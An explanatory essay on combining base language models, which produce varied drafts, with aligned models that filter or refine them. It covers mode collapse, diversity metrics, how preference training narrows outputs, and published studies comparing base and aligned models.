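# Using base language models to draft and aligned models to filter or refine

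## Base models, aligned models and the argument for combining them

A large language model continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. Developers first train a base model, which only predicts text. They then train it further to produce an aligned model, the kind behind chat assistants, which follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Aligned models give much better answers, but they tend to give nearly the same answer each time, which researchers call mode collapse. A base model asked the same question ten times will usually produce ten rather different texts, some of them useless and occasionally one that is dangerous.

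Several research groups have tried combining base and aligned models. The base model supplies varied drafts, each a single sampled output, and the aligned model picks among them, edits them or writes part of the text. The aim is to keep the variety of a base model's output without its nonsense or harmful content. This would be useful for writing fiction, brainstorming and generating training data for other models.

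### From next-word probabilities to an assistant

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, explain the basic operation of a language model with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model's network gives every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary a score u for coming next. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(u_i) for each token i by the sum of exp(u_j) over all tokens. In a toy vocabulary of four words, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

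To write text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and computes the probabilities for the next token. This is called sampling. After "all", the word "the" has probability 0.77, so the model continues with "all the" about 34% of the time (0.44 × 0.77). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens in this way gives the probability of any continuation of a prompt. For a base model, the probabilities of all possible continuations form the pretraining distribution.

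Temperature, written τ, controls how random the draws are. The program divides every score by τ before the softmax. Jurafsky and Martin calculate the probabilities of the same four words at several temperatures. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At τ = 10 all four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, so a high setting makes both apt but rare words and nonsensical words more likely.

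Even at τ = 1, rare words cause trouble. Each odd token is improbable, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that there are so many that their combined probability is high enough to produce weird sentences. If that combined probability is 1% at every step, an answer of 100 tokens contains at least one odd token with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and the model conditions all later tokens on it. A common remedy is top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a share p of the probability, often 0.9.

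The probabilities come from pretraining. The developers run billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, through the network, and at each position they adjust the weights to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. A model minimizes this loss by matching frequencies, so if a quarter of the texts that begin a certain way continue with "Maine", the best probability for "Maine" is a quarter. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a paper on building AI systems for people with differing values, makes the related point that this objective encourages a model to learn how its training population speaks. The pretraining distribution describes people only indirectly, though, because it is a distribution of web text, and Jurafsky and Martin note that authors from the US and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the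 data.

A base model has not been trained to follow requests, so users have to write text that the desired answer would naturally continue. "Q: Who wrote The Origin of Species? A:" works because the web is full of question lists. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, got metaphors from base models with the unfinished sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The wording of this text matters more than one might expect, because the probability of every word the model generates depends on it.

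Developers make the aligned model in three further stages. In instruction tuning, they continue training with the same loss on a collection of instructions and good responses. In preference training, they show the model pairs of responses to the same instruction, where people or another model have chosen one response and rejected the other, and train it to produce the chosen kind. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the instruction asks how to embezzle money and the chosen response is a refusal. Many developers also add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as arithmetic puzzles.

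Preference training favors high-scoring answers rather than matching frequencies. The usual reinforcement-learning objective is the average score of the model's answers, minus a penalty of weight β for drifting away from the starting model. At the optimum, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its score, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If an answer starts at 20% and beats all its rivals by one point, with β = 0.2, its multiplier relative to theirs is e^5, about 148, and it ends up with 97% of the probability. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but it pushes a modest lead in score toward near certainty. Preference training is not the only cause of this concentration, since Fortier and colleagues found answers already bunched together after instruction tuning alone.

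### Ten answers to one question

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a request for a summer trip destination in the US. Both models get the same request, written for the base model as a question followed by "Answer:". The answers in the table are invented to illustrate the pattern.

| | Base model | Aligned model |
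|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acadia, before the August crowds. | Yellowstone National Park, for the geysers and wildlife. |
| 2 | Yellowstone. | How about Yellowstone? The geysers are unforgettable. |
| 3 | New Orleans, if you can stand the heat. | Yellowstone National Park is a fantastic choice. |
| 4 | The Outer Banks. Rent a house with friends. | I'd suggest Yellowstone, home to bison and hot springs. |
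| 5 | yellowstone, we went in 2009 | Yellowstone! Plan on three or four days. |
| 6 | Question: Suggest a winter trip destination in the US. | A great option is Yellowstone National Park. |
| 7 | Duluth. Lake Superior stays cold all July. | Consider Yosemite, with its waterfalls and granite cliffs. |
| 8 | Marfa, Texas | Yellowstone is hard to beat in summer. |
| 9 | summer summer cheap flights US hotel 2014 | The Grand Canyon, a true natural wonder. |
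| 10 | The flooded quarry near us. Climb the fence, nobody checks. | Yellowstone National Park, ideal for families. |

The aligned column has three different destinations and no bad answers. The base column has six sensible destinations, one of them twice, but it also has a draft that continues the list of questions, one that is junk text and one with a suggestion that could lead to someone drowning. Measured differences between base and aligned models are about this large. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from Meta's Llama-3-8B and from its aligned version, using open-ended requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The base model's ten answers had 8.13 distinct meanings on average, and the aligned model's had 2.58. A separate model trained to score answers gave the base model an average of 1.28 and the aligned model 7.62.

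### Measuring breadth

Breadth here means the number of different acceptable ideas across repeated answers to one prompt. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) calls this kind of variety per-input diversity and distinguishes it from variety across different prompts. The distinction matters because a model that always recommends Yellowstone for a trip and the same pasta for dinner still looks varied when tested with one sample per prompt.

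Four measures are in common use, and the first five base drafts in the table are enough to work through them.

The most popular measure of breadth is mean cosine similarity. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is close to 1 when the texts are alike, and the score is the average cosine over all pairs of answers. A lower score means more breadth. If the two Yellowstone drafts have a cosine of 0.9, each has 0.6 with Acadia (another national park), and every other pair has 0.4, then the ten pairs add up to 4.9 and the mean is 0.49.

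One can also group the answers by meaning and count the groups, which here gives 4 distinct meanings among 5 answers. The benchmark method that Wang and colleagues used groups answers with a classifier trained on human judgments of whether two answers are functionally equivalent. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses a language model to judge each pair, then puts any answers linked by a chain of matches into one group. This can merge answers that differ in meaning. If "Yellowstone" matches "Yellowstone and Grand Teton", and that matches "Grand Teton", all three are counted as one idea.

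Entropy over meanings uses the same groups but also accounts for their sizes. If group k holds a share p_k of the answers, the entropy is −Σ p_k ln p_k. It is zero when all answers share one meaning and ln n when all n answers differ in meaning. The five drafts have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so their entropy is 1.33 out of a maximum of 1.61. The simple count is the same for a 9-to-1 split between two ideas as for a 5-to-5 split, but the entropy is 0.33 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Some versions, including that of Wang and colleagues, weight each group by the probability the model assigned to its answers instead of by its number of answers.

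Measuring coverage requires a list of categories made in advance. For example, if a travel editor recognizes six kinds of trip (national park, city, beach, lake, mountain town and road trip), the five drafts cover three of them.

The substitutions in the next table show how these scores can mislead. The second row replaces the repeated Yellowstone draft with the junk string and assumes a cosine of 0.2 between the junk and everything else. The third row uses the aligned model's first five answers and assumes a cosine of 0.9 for each pair. The last row keeps their advice but rewrites it as a haiku, a packing list, a letter, a radio advertisement and a timetable, and assumes a cosine of 0.7.

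| Set of five answers | Mean cosine (lower = broader) | Distinct meanings | Entropy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base drafts 1 to 5 | 0.49 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 of 6 |
| Same, with junk in place of the repeat | 0.34 | 5 | 1.61 | 3 of 6 |
| Aligned answers 1 to 5 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| Same advice in five formats | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 6 |

Adding gibberish improves the cosine, the count and the entropy. It doesn't change coverage, because the editor's list has no entry for gibberish. But a good idea missing from the list doesn't raise coverage either, and such ideas are the main reason for using a base model. Rewording improves the cosine but leaves the three idea-based scores unchanged.

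Scores based on shared words are even easier to inflate. One of them, distinct-1, divides the number of different words by the total number of words. "Visit Yellowstone this July" printed twice scores 4/8, while pairing it with "Try Yellowstone in summer" scores 7/8 without adding a new idea. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when testing a system that randomly chose which of two models would write the next token. The system did well on word-based scores but produced none of the best trade-offs on semantic entropy.

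Cosine values also mean different things for different prompts. Among the metaphors that Fortier and colleagues drew from the Llama 3.1 base model, those that called time a river had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.69, and those that called nostalgia a time machine had 0.91, although each set repeats a single idea. A cosine of 0.7 can therefore mean total repetition on one prompt and some variety on another, so it is only safe to compare systems that answer the same prompts. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports that the correlation between entropy over meanings and the cosine and word-based scores varies from task to task, and attributes this to the older scores mainly capturing wording. That is plausible, but disagreement with cosine does not by itself make entropy the better measure. Agreement with human groupings would be stronger evidence.

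Diversity measures also depend on sample size. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 50 model answers per prompt with about three human ones. It averages over pairs because ratios such as distinct-1 shrink as the pool of text grows. The count of distinct meanings, by contrast, can only rise with more answers, so a count of eight is uninformative without the number of answers it came from.

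Every score except coverage can be high for bad answers, so measuring breadth in the sense used here also requires checking that the answers are acceptable. For this reason, Wang and colleagues plot each diversity score against a quality score. One of their two quality scores is perplexity under the aligned model, which measures roughly how unlikely the text is under that model. This score tends to penalize answers that the aligned model would rarely give, even good ones, so it may understate what a base model contributes.

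### Many answers, or one answer with much in it

An aligned model could answer the travel question with the same list of ten destinations every time. Its answers would not vary at all, yet each reader would see ten ideas. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish variety within one answer from variety across answers in their definitions.

For a question x, they define the Overton window W(x) as the set of all reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if some inconclusive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from political science, where it means the range of policies the public finds acceptable. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response contains the whole window, either as a list of answers or as a synthesis of them. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a group G if it is as likely to give each answer as G is. If 30%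 of American travelers would name a beach, such a model names a beach in 30% of its samples.

Each notion has limits that its proposers acknowledge. The Overton version needs long answers, and someone has to decide which views fall inside the window. A bad choice leads to false balance. The distributional version needs a target population, which a general-purpose assistant does not obviously have, and for many open-ended questions nobody knows how often people would give each answer. It also reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless it is also limited to reasonable ones.

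Breadth across answers is weaker than either. The answers in the table's base column are varied, but their proportions may not match those of any real group, and they may never cover the whole window. Which notion matters depends on the use. Someone planning one holiday is better off with a single good list. A researcher simulating survey respondents needs the right proportions. A company whose assistant answers a million people, or a laboratory generating a million training examples, needs answers that differ from one another. Systems that combine base and aligned models mostly aim at this last case, but they can also serve a single reader. Sorensen and colleagues suggest sampling a model many times to simulate an Overton window, then training a model to synthesize the samples.

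### The argument for combining the models

Designs differ in how they use the aligned model. In filtering, the aligned model, or a scoring model trained in a similar way, discards some drafts and leaves the rest unchanged. In rewriting, the aligned model edits each draft while keeping its idea. In token-level mixing, the two models write one text together, and a rule determines which one supplies the next token. Another approach merges the two models into one, as *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* does, which leaves no second model to check the first.

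The case for all of these designs rests on the same five premises:

1. The base model produces useful variety that its aligned version rarely produces.
2. An affordable number of drafts reaches that variety.
3. The aligned model can select or repair drafts without discarding what is unusual.
4. The aligned model removes the unsafe and incoherent drafts.
5. No simpler method gives the same variety.

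Much of the disagreement about the variety in base models' output is over how useful it is. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) directly supports its usefulness, partly through a small contest in which human judges found the base model's poems the most original. But when Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." before their unfinished sentence, 87% of the Llama 3.1 base model's metaphors for time came to compare it to a river. Some of the sameness of aligned models may already come from pretraining, and a careless prompt will bring it out.

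The cost of this approach depends partly on how many drafts it needs. If a good idea appears in a share q of drafts, the chance that at least one of n drafts contains it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For an idea with q = 1%, ten drafts give a chance of about 10%, a hundred give 63%, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. (Where answers are checkable, as in mathematics or programming, researchers report a similar quantity called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.) Filtering adds to the cost because it discards drafts. If the filter's acceptance rate, the share of drafts it keeps, is 5%, a user who wants ten texts has to generate about 200. Token-level mixing discards no finished drafts, but it may have to run both models at every step.

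The premise that an aligned model will keep unusual answers seems to me the weakest in theory, because the model would have to approve answers that its training taught it not to give.

If Acadia and Marfa each appear in 10% of drafts, and the filter keeps 80% of the Acadia drafts but only 20% of the Marfa drafts, Acadia will be four times as common as Marfa after filtering. A few rounds of such filtering could leave the base model's drafts with the same narrow range as the aligned model's, at greater expense. Rewriting carries a similar risk, since an editing model could turn a draft about Marfa, Texas into a paragraph about national parks.

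Safety is a reason to make the filter stricter. A base model has had no training in refusing, so it will sometimes write drafts like the flooded quarry, and the aligned model has to catch them. A stricter filter catches more of them, but the aligned model would seldom give either the quarry or the Marfa answer, so a filter that scores typicality will struggle to drop the quarry and keep Marfa. Wang and colleagues, who mix the models token by token, acknowledge that more diversity might amplify harmful output, and they recommend running their system with standard content filtering or moderation.

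Even if the other four premises hold, a combined system is pointless if an aligned model alone can do the job. Two easy things to try are raising the aligned model's temperature and asking it for ten different destinations in one answer. West and Potts found that their aligned models leaned heavily toward 7 when asked for one random number between 0 and 10, but spread their choices much more evenly when asked for ten numbers at once. Running two models costs more than running one, so a combined system has to beat the best of these single-model methods, not just an aligned model at its default settings.

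## What alignment removes from a base model's range of outputs

A combined system is worth building only if the base model produces good answers that its aligned version rarely gives. In nearly every comparison, base models' answers vary more than aligned models' answers. Researchers disagree about how much of the extra variety is useful.

### Numbers, games and poems

West and Potts looked for tasks in which predictability is a fault. They compared the base model Llama 3.1, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), with four aligned versions. Meta made one of these, Llama-Instruct, and the other three come from Tulu, an open set of training recipes. Tulu-SFT was trained only with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Tulu-DPO was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference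 training, and Tulu-Full with instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid replies. The base models chose numbers much more evenly than any aligned version, though less evenly than a real random number generator. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, as people tend to do, so alignment seems to have strengthened a bias from pretraining.

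West and Potts also raised the temperature of each aligned 8B model, up to 3, until its next token was at least as uncertain as the base model's. The aligned models were still further from equal shares than the base models. They concluded that the extra randomness mostly produced invalid replies.

Asking for ten numbers at once evens out the totals, partly because aligned models avoid repeating numbers within a list. Ten fair draws from eleven integers usually contain three repeats, and only about one list in 650 has none. The base models' lists most often had three repeats, while the aligned models' lists most often had none. Avoiding repeats makes the lists less random, but it is useful to someone who wants ten different holiday ideas.

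Aligned models also give too little variety when asked for random names. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, asked three of them for a random English first name 1,000 times each. Each model returned between 129 and 225 different names, while 1,000 draws from US birth records gave 714. One model, Google's Gemma, answered "Anya" about 40% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues note in a footnote that GPT-2, an early base model, was also far from uniform when completing a sentence about rolling a twenty-sided die.

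West and Potts then had the models play games. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that had access to the probabilities of the model's next move and played whatever beat the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched the most likely place. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

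| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column but still fell far short of random play. In rock-paper-scissors, its most likely move typically had a probability near one half, while the ideal is one third. The 70B Llama-Instruct was almost completely predictable in some rounds, and all the aligned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

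These results show that alignment distorts the proportions of a model's outputs. They are weaker evidence about its effect on ideas, since every model can name all three moves. A program that needs a random move also doesn't need a base model, because it can call a random number generator. The poems are closer to the kind of task a combined system is meant for.

West and Potts asked the 70B models for four-line poems on everyday topics. For each of four topics, they took five poems each from the base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full, and ran separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. People recruited online compared 60 random pairs per contest. A base model poem won the originality contest on all four topics, the preference contest on one and the pleasantness contest on none.

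Three of Llama-Instruct's five coffee poems begin with "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". All five of its poems about sleep begin with "Softly". By contrast, the base model's coffee poems include one about caffeine molecules docking in the brain and one in which the coffee tempts drinkers to add poison.

If the three models were evenly matched, one particular model would win on originality in all four topics by chance about once in 81 tries, so the result is probably real. But the contest was small, with only four topics and about eight comparisons per poem. The judges found the base model's poems the most original of the three models' but liked them least, giving them a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15.

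### Why preference training narrows the range

Part of this loss follows from the reinforcement-learning objective described earlier, which rewards a high average score and penalizes drift from the starting model. If p_base(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training and r(y) the answer's score, the objective is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p_base(y)].

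The second sum, which measures the drift, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. At the best p, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This means that r(y) − β ln[p(y) / p_base(y)] must be the same for every answer. Solving for p(y) gives the rule from the previous section:

p(y) ∝ p_base(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose a base model is asked for a trip idea. It names Yellowstone 20% of the time, Acadia 10% and Marfa 10%, and writes junk the other 60%. A scoring model gives Yellowstone and Acadia 1 each, Marfa 0.5 because it is an odd suggestion, and junk −1.

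| Answer | Score | Base model | After training, β = 0.25 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellowstone | 1 | 20% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| Acadia | 1 | 10% | 31.9% | 33.3% |
| Marfa | 0.5 | 10% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Junk | −1 | 60% | 0.06% | about 0 |

Training removes the junk answers, as intended. Yellowstone stays exactly twice as likely as Acadia, because answers with equal scores keep the same ratio of probabilities. But Marfa, a good answer with a slightly lower score, falls from one in ten samples to about one in 450. To have a 95% chance of seeing Marfa at least once, a user needs 29 samples from the base model and more than 1,300 from the model trained with β = 0.1.

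So under the formula, whether alignment destroys good variety depends on whether the scores track quality alone or also reward familiarity. West and Potts's poem contests give a little evidence that they also reward familiarity. People's overall preferences had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, and developers train on preferences like these.

Researchers disagree about how much of the base model's diversity this formula preserves. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 paper by Korbak, Perez and Buckley for the view that the KL penalty lets the trained model keep some properties of the base distribution, and infers that some of its diversity should survive. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by GX-Chen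 and colleagues arguing that the same objective is designed to produce a single peak. Both views can be right, because the formula preserves the base model's ratio between answers with equal scores but strongly favors answers with higher scores. Scoring models give finely graded scores, so exact ties are rare, and with β = 0.1, a lead of only 0.3 multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 20.

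The formula also covers only one stage of alignment. Karouzos and colleagues tracked the loss of breadth during the training of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model after every stage, along with its training data. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from arithmetic to story writing, and measured breadth as the average cosine distance between answers (one minus the cosine similarity).

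Olmo 3 comes in several lines that start from the same base model. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before answering, and its 2.3 million instruction-tuning examples come from only two other models. The Instruct line answers directly, and its examples come from a wider mix of sources. A third line, RL-Zero, goes straight to reinforcement learning without instruction tuning or DPO.

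| Line | Change at instruction tuning | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Base breadth left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Think line loses most of its breadth before any preference training, a loss the formula cannot explain. Instruction tuning makes a model match the frequencies in its examples, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep drop to examples from two similar teachers, though they did not vary the data while holding everything else fixed. The Instruct line starts its instruction tuning from the Think model, so its figure partly reflects further training undoing some of an earlier collapse.

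RL-Zero keeps almost all of the base model's breadth, which is also surprising. Its training has no KL penalty, so β in the formula is effectively zero and all the probability should end up on the highest-scoring answers. Two likely reasons are that its rewards depend on whether an answer is right, so many different answers tie for the top score, and that training stops well short of the optimum. But RL-Zero models solve between 50% and 61% of a set of school arithmetic problems on the first try, compared with 93% for the Think model, and their stories are no better than the base model's.

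Studies of earlier Olmo models found the biggest loss at a different stage. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven et al., 2025) found that DPO caused the largest loss in OLMo and OLMo 2. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports a drop at every stage of OLMo 2 in preregistered tests, measured by how improbable each new answer is under a language model given the earlier ones. All of these results are for models with about 7 billion parameters. The stage that causes the largest loss seems to depend on the training data, but every study found an overall drop from base to final model.

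### Whether alignment mostly removes bad answers

Wang and colleagues counted about eight distinct meanings among ten answers from a base model and fewer than three among ten from an aligned model, but the base model's answers got far lower ratings from their scoring model. A filter would help if two of the base model's ten answers were excellent and eight were bad, but not if all ten were mediocre, and an average score doesn't distinguish these cases.

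Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that alignment removes little worth recovering. They think it mainly suppresses unhelpful answers and combines information that a base model spreads over many short answers into one long one. If they are right, the variety once found across answers now appears within each answer.

One study compared answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its aligned version, Llama 2 Chat. It drew five answers from each model to each of 434 short questions about controversial subjects, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, and 50 open-ended questions, such as how to manage one's time better. On the controversial questions, GPT-4 rated the base answers 2.21 out of 5 for helpfulness and the aligned answers 4.78. The aligned answers were about eleven times as long. They were also more alike, with two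 aligned answers to the same question sharing 36% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 17% for two base answers.

Lake and colleagues checked whether the aligned model was leaving out anything useful by comparing each of its answers with five base-model answers to the same open-ended question. GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer the aligned answer covered and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. The base answers with the most new content were usually unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what was in the aligned answer.

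They then sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most base answers took one side, while most aligned answers presented both. The aligned model was also much more consistent from sample to sample.

Finally, Lake and colleagues tried to make the base model imitate the aligned one without further training, by prompting it with example questions and aligned answers, plus a summary of the aligned answer they wanted. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five base answers resembled the aligned answer about as much as two aligned answers resembled each other (0.33 against 0.34 on their word-overlap measure). They take this as evidence that aligned behavior is already present in the base model. The summary makes the task much easier, though, so I would not put much weight on this result.

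The coverage test is the most important one for combined systems, but it has three weaknesses. Lake and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes unusual answers rarer. They drew only five base answers per question, so an idea that appears in 1% of drafts had about a 5% chance of being included. Their judge was GPT-4, itself an aligned model, which may rate helpful new content as unhelpful because it is unusual.

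Lake and colleagues' choice of questions also favors their conclusion. One reply can contain ten tips on managing time, but a reply to a request for a short story cannot sensibly contain ten stories. They acknowledge that their two sets of English questions do not cover the full range of uses, and that larger models might behave differently.

### Separating lost mistakes from lost ideas

Later studies tried to count only the good answers. Shypula and colleagues wrote 108 programming prompts that describe a function's input but not what the function should do, so a model can write any program that accepts the input. They sampled 32 programs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and their aligned versions. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors on a set of test inputs, and two programs as the same if they gave identical outputs on all of them.

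Shypula and colleagues measured how varied models' programs are, using a setup that doesn't need a language model to judge what a program means. Base models looked the most varied when the score measured similarity alone, but very few of their programs worked. When the score took validity into account, models with preference training scored higher than both base models and models with only instruction tuning.

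However, the printed formula for scoring programs counts a working program and a broken one as two different ideas. A model that wrote the same working program 16 times and failed 16 times would score 0.52, while one that wrote it 32 times would score 0. The formula for stories avoids this by multiplying each pair's difference by the quality of both stories. Preference-trained models again beat base models on 100 story prompts, where GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity. The general result therefore doesn't depend on the flaw, although the size of the effect for programs might.

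The preference-trained models' working programs were more repetitive than those of the models with only instruction tuning. The preference-trained models still did better overall because many more of their programs worked. This affects which model should write the drafts in a combined system. Suppose 20% of a base model's programs work and 90% of those are distinct, while 95% of an aligned model's programs work and 40% of those are distinct. Out of 32 drafts, the base model gives about 6 distinct working programs and the aligned model about 12. But if drafting continues until ten programs work, the base model needs about 50 drafts and gives 9 distinct working programs, while the aligned model needs about 11 drafts and gives 4. The base model is better when drafting takes little compute and each accepted text takes a lot of effort to use, for example because a person has to read it.

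Karouzos and colleagues measured the two kinds of loss on six tasks with checkable answers. They calculated breadth among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. The share of the loss that remained among correct answers is real narrowing, and the rest comes from mistakes disappearing.

| Task | Share of lost breadth that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
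| Mathematics problems (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

They conclude that Lake and colleagues and their critics are both right, to degrees that depend on the task. On some of these tasks, the base model's correct answers varied little to begin with. On the school arithmetic problems, about half of the base model's 16 answers were correct, and these were equivalent to 1.7 different answers on the Vendi score, which runs from 1 when all answers are the same to 16 when they are all unrelated. The aligned models had about 15 correct answers, equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.6 different ones.

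The loss is much larger in story writing. The base model's 16 stories were equivalent to 6.9 different ones, and the aligned models' to about 2.6. However, the aligned models used a wider range of words. The Think model's score for word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* reviews other work in which instruction-tuned models also had more varied wording and less varied content than their base models. Some of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because some measure variety of words and others measure variety of ideas.

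GPT-4.1 mini preferred the aligned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This compares typical stories, but a filter needs only the best ones. West and Potts found that the base model's poems had the worst median rank for preference but still included one winner out of four. None of these studies compared the best of many base-model stories with the best of many aligned ones, which is the comparison a filtering system depends on.

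On questions about contested values, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's breadth. But an aligned model would score just as low if it gave the same balanced answer 16 times, and Lake and colleagues found that aligned models often give balanced answers. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot show which viewpoints have disappeared.

Alignment removes usable variety from a base model's outputs, and most of that variety seems to be in creative and open-ended work. On tasks with right answers, the aligned model's higher success rate often makes up for its reduced variety, at least when the number of drafts is small.

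### How closely a base model follows human writing

Base models are appealing because their variety comes from people. Peeperkorn and colleagues tested this against human stories from a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories. They took 53 prompts and kept 50 human stories for each, from a collection that predates the wide use of language models. They then generated 50 stories per prompt from five base models and their aligned versions: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, OLMo and OLMo 2.

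One of their measures, recall, estimates how much of the human range a model covers. It represents every story as a point, draws a sphere around each generated story that extends to its third-nearest generated neighbor, and calculates the share of human stories that fall inside any sphere. Precision is the share of generated stories that fall inside the same kind of spheres drawn around human stories. Alignment raised precision and lowered recall, which means the aligned models' stories more often resembled human stories but covered a smaller part of what people write.

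However, Peeperkorn and colleagues gave the base models the first 20 tokens of a human story as well as the prompt, because with the prompt alone the models often produced repetitive text or something that was not a story. Each of the 50 samples started from a different human opening, which supplied some of the variety. The aligned models got the same openings, so the comparison between base and aligned models is fair. But a base model working from the prompt alone may cover less of the human range than these results suggest.

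Newer base models are also trained on text written by language models. Peeperkorn and colleagues remark that data without such text has become hard to find. Suppose 20% of people name Yellowstone and 10% name Marfa, and that 30% of the relevant training text comes from chatbots that name Yellowstone 80% of the time and never name Marfa. A base model that matches this data perfectly will name Yellowstone 38% of the time and Marfa 7%. The effect can build up over generations of models. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues, which found that training repeatedly on model-written text makes rare outputs disappear.

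The word "base" also covers more kinds of training than it used to. The Olmo 3 base model, released in 2025, was first trained on about 6 trillion tokens from a collection called Dolma 3 Mix, then on another 100 billion from Dolmino Mix in a stage called midtraining, and finally to handle longer texts. The midtraining data is less than 2% of the total, but it may affect the model's style disproportionately because it comes late in training. If a developer fills that stage with questions and answers or model-written text, the base model will already behave somewhat like an assistant before alignment begins.

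Olmo 3's developers publish the model's training data, so anyone can check how much of it is instructional or model-written. When a developer releases only the weights, outsiders have to estimate this from the model's drafts.

Combined systems also need a base model that its developer has released. West and Potts note that most people use only aligned models, and all the experiments here rely on models with downloadable weights. Most of those models date from 2023 and 2024. Olmo 3 is the only one from 2025, and Karouzos and colleagues tested it only at 7 billion parameters, so there is little direct evidence about how much usable variety the largest recent base models contain.

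## Filtering a base model's drafts

Filtering is the simplest way to combine the models. The aligned model only chooses among the base model's drafts, so one short formula describes everything the system can produce.

### What an accept-or-reject filter can produce

Let p_base(y) be the probability that the base model writes draft y, and let a(y) be the chance that the filter accepts y. For a fixed rule, a(y) is 0 or 1. For a judge that gives different verdicts on different runs, it lies somewhere in between. The probability that the next draft is y and passes the filter is p_base(y) a(y), and adding this up over all drafts gives the acceptance rate:

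Z = Σ p_base(y) a(y).

After a rejection the system draws a new draft. The chance that it rejects k drafts and then accepts y is (1 − Z)^k p_base(y) a(y). Summing over every possible k multiplies p_base(y) a(y) by 1/Z, so the system's output follows

p_out(y) = p_base(y) a(y) / Z.

The formula also works for an idea that many drafts express, where a is the average acceptance of those drafts.

If the base model never samples an idea, p_base is zero and so is p_out, however good the filter is. When Fortier and colleagues used a chatbot-style opening, 87% of the base model's metaphors for time were rivers. A filter that rejects rivers would help, but it would need about eight drafts per accepted text and could only choose from the other 13%. A better prompt would change p_base itself, which no filter can do.

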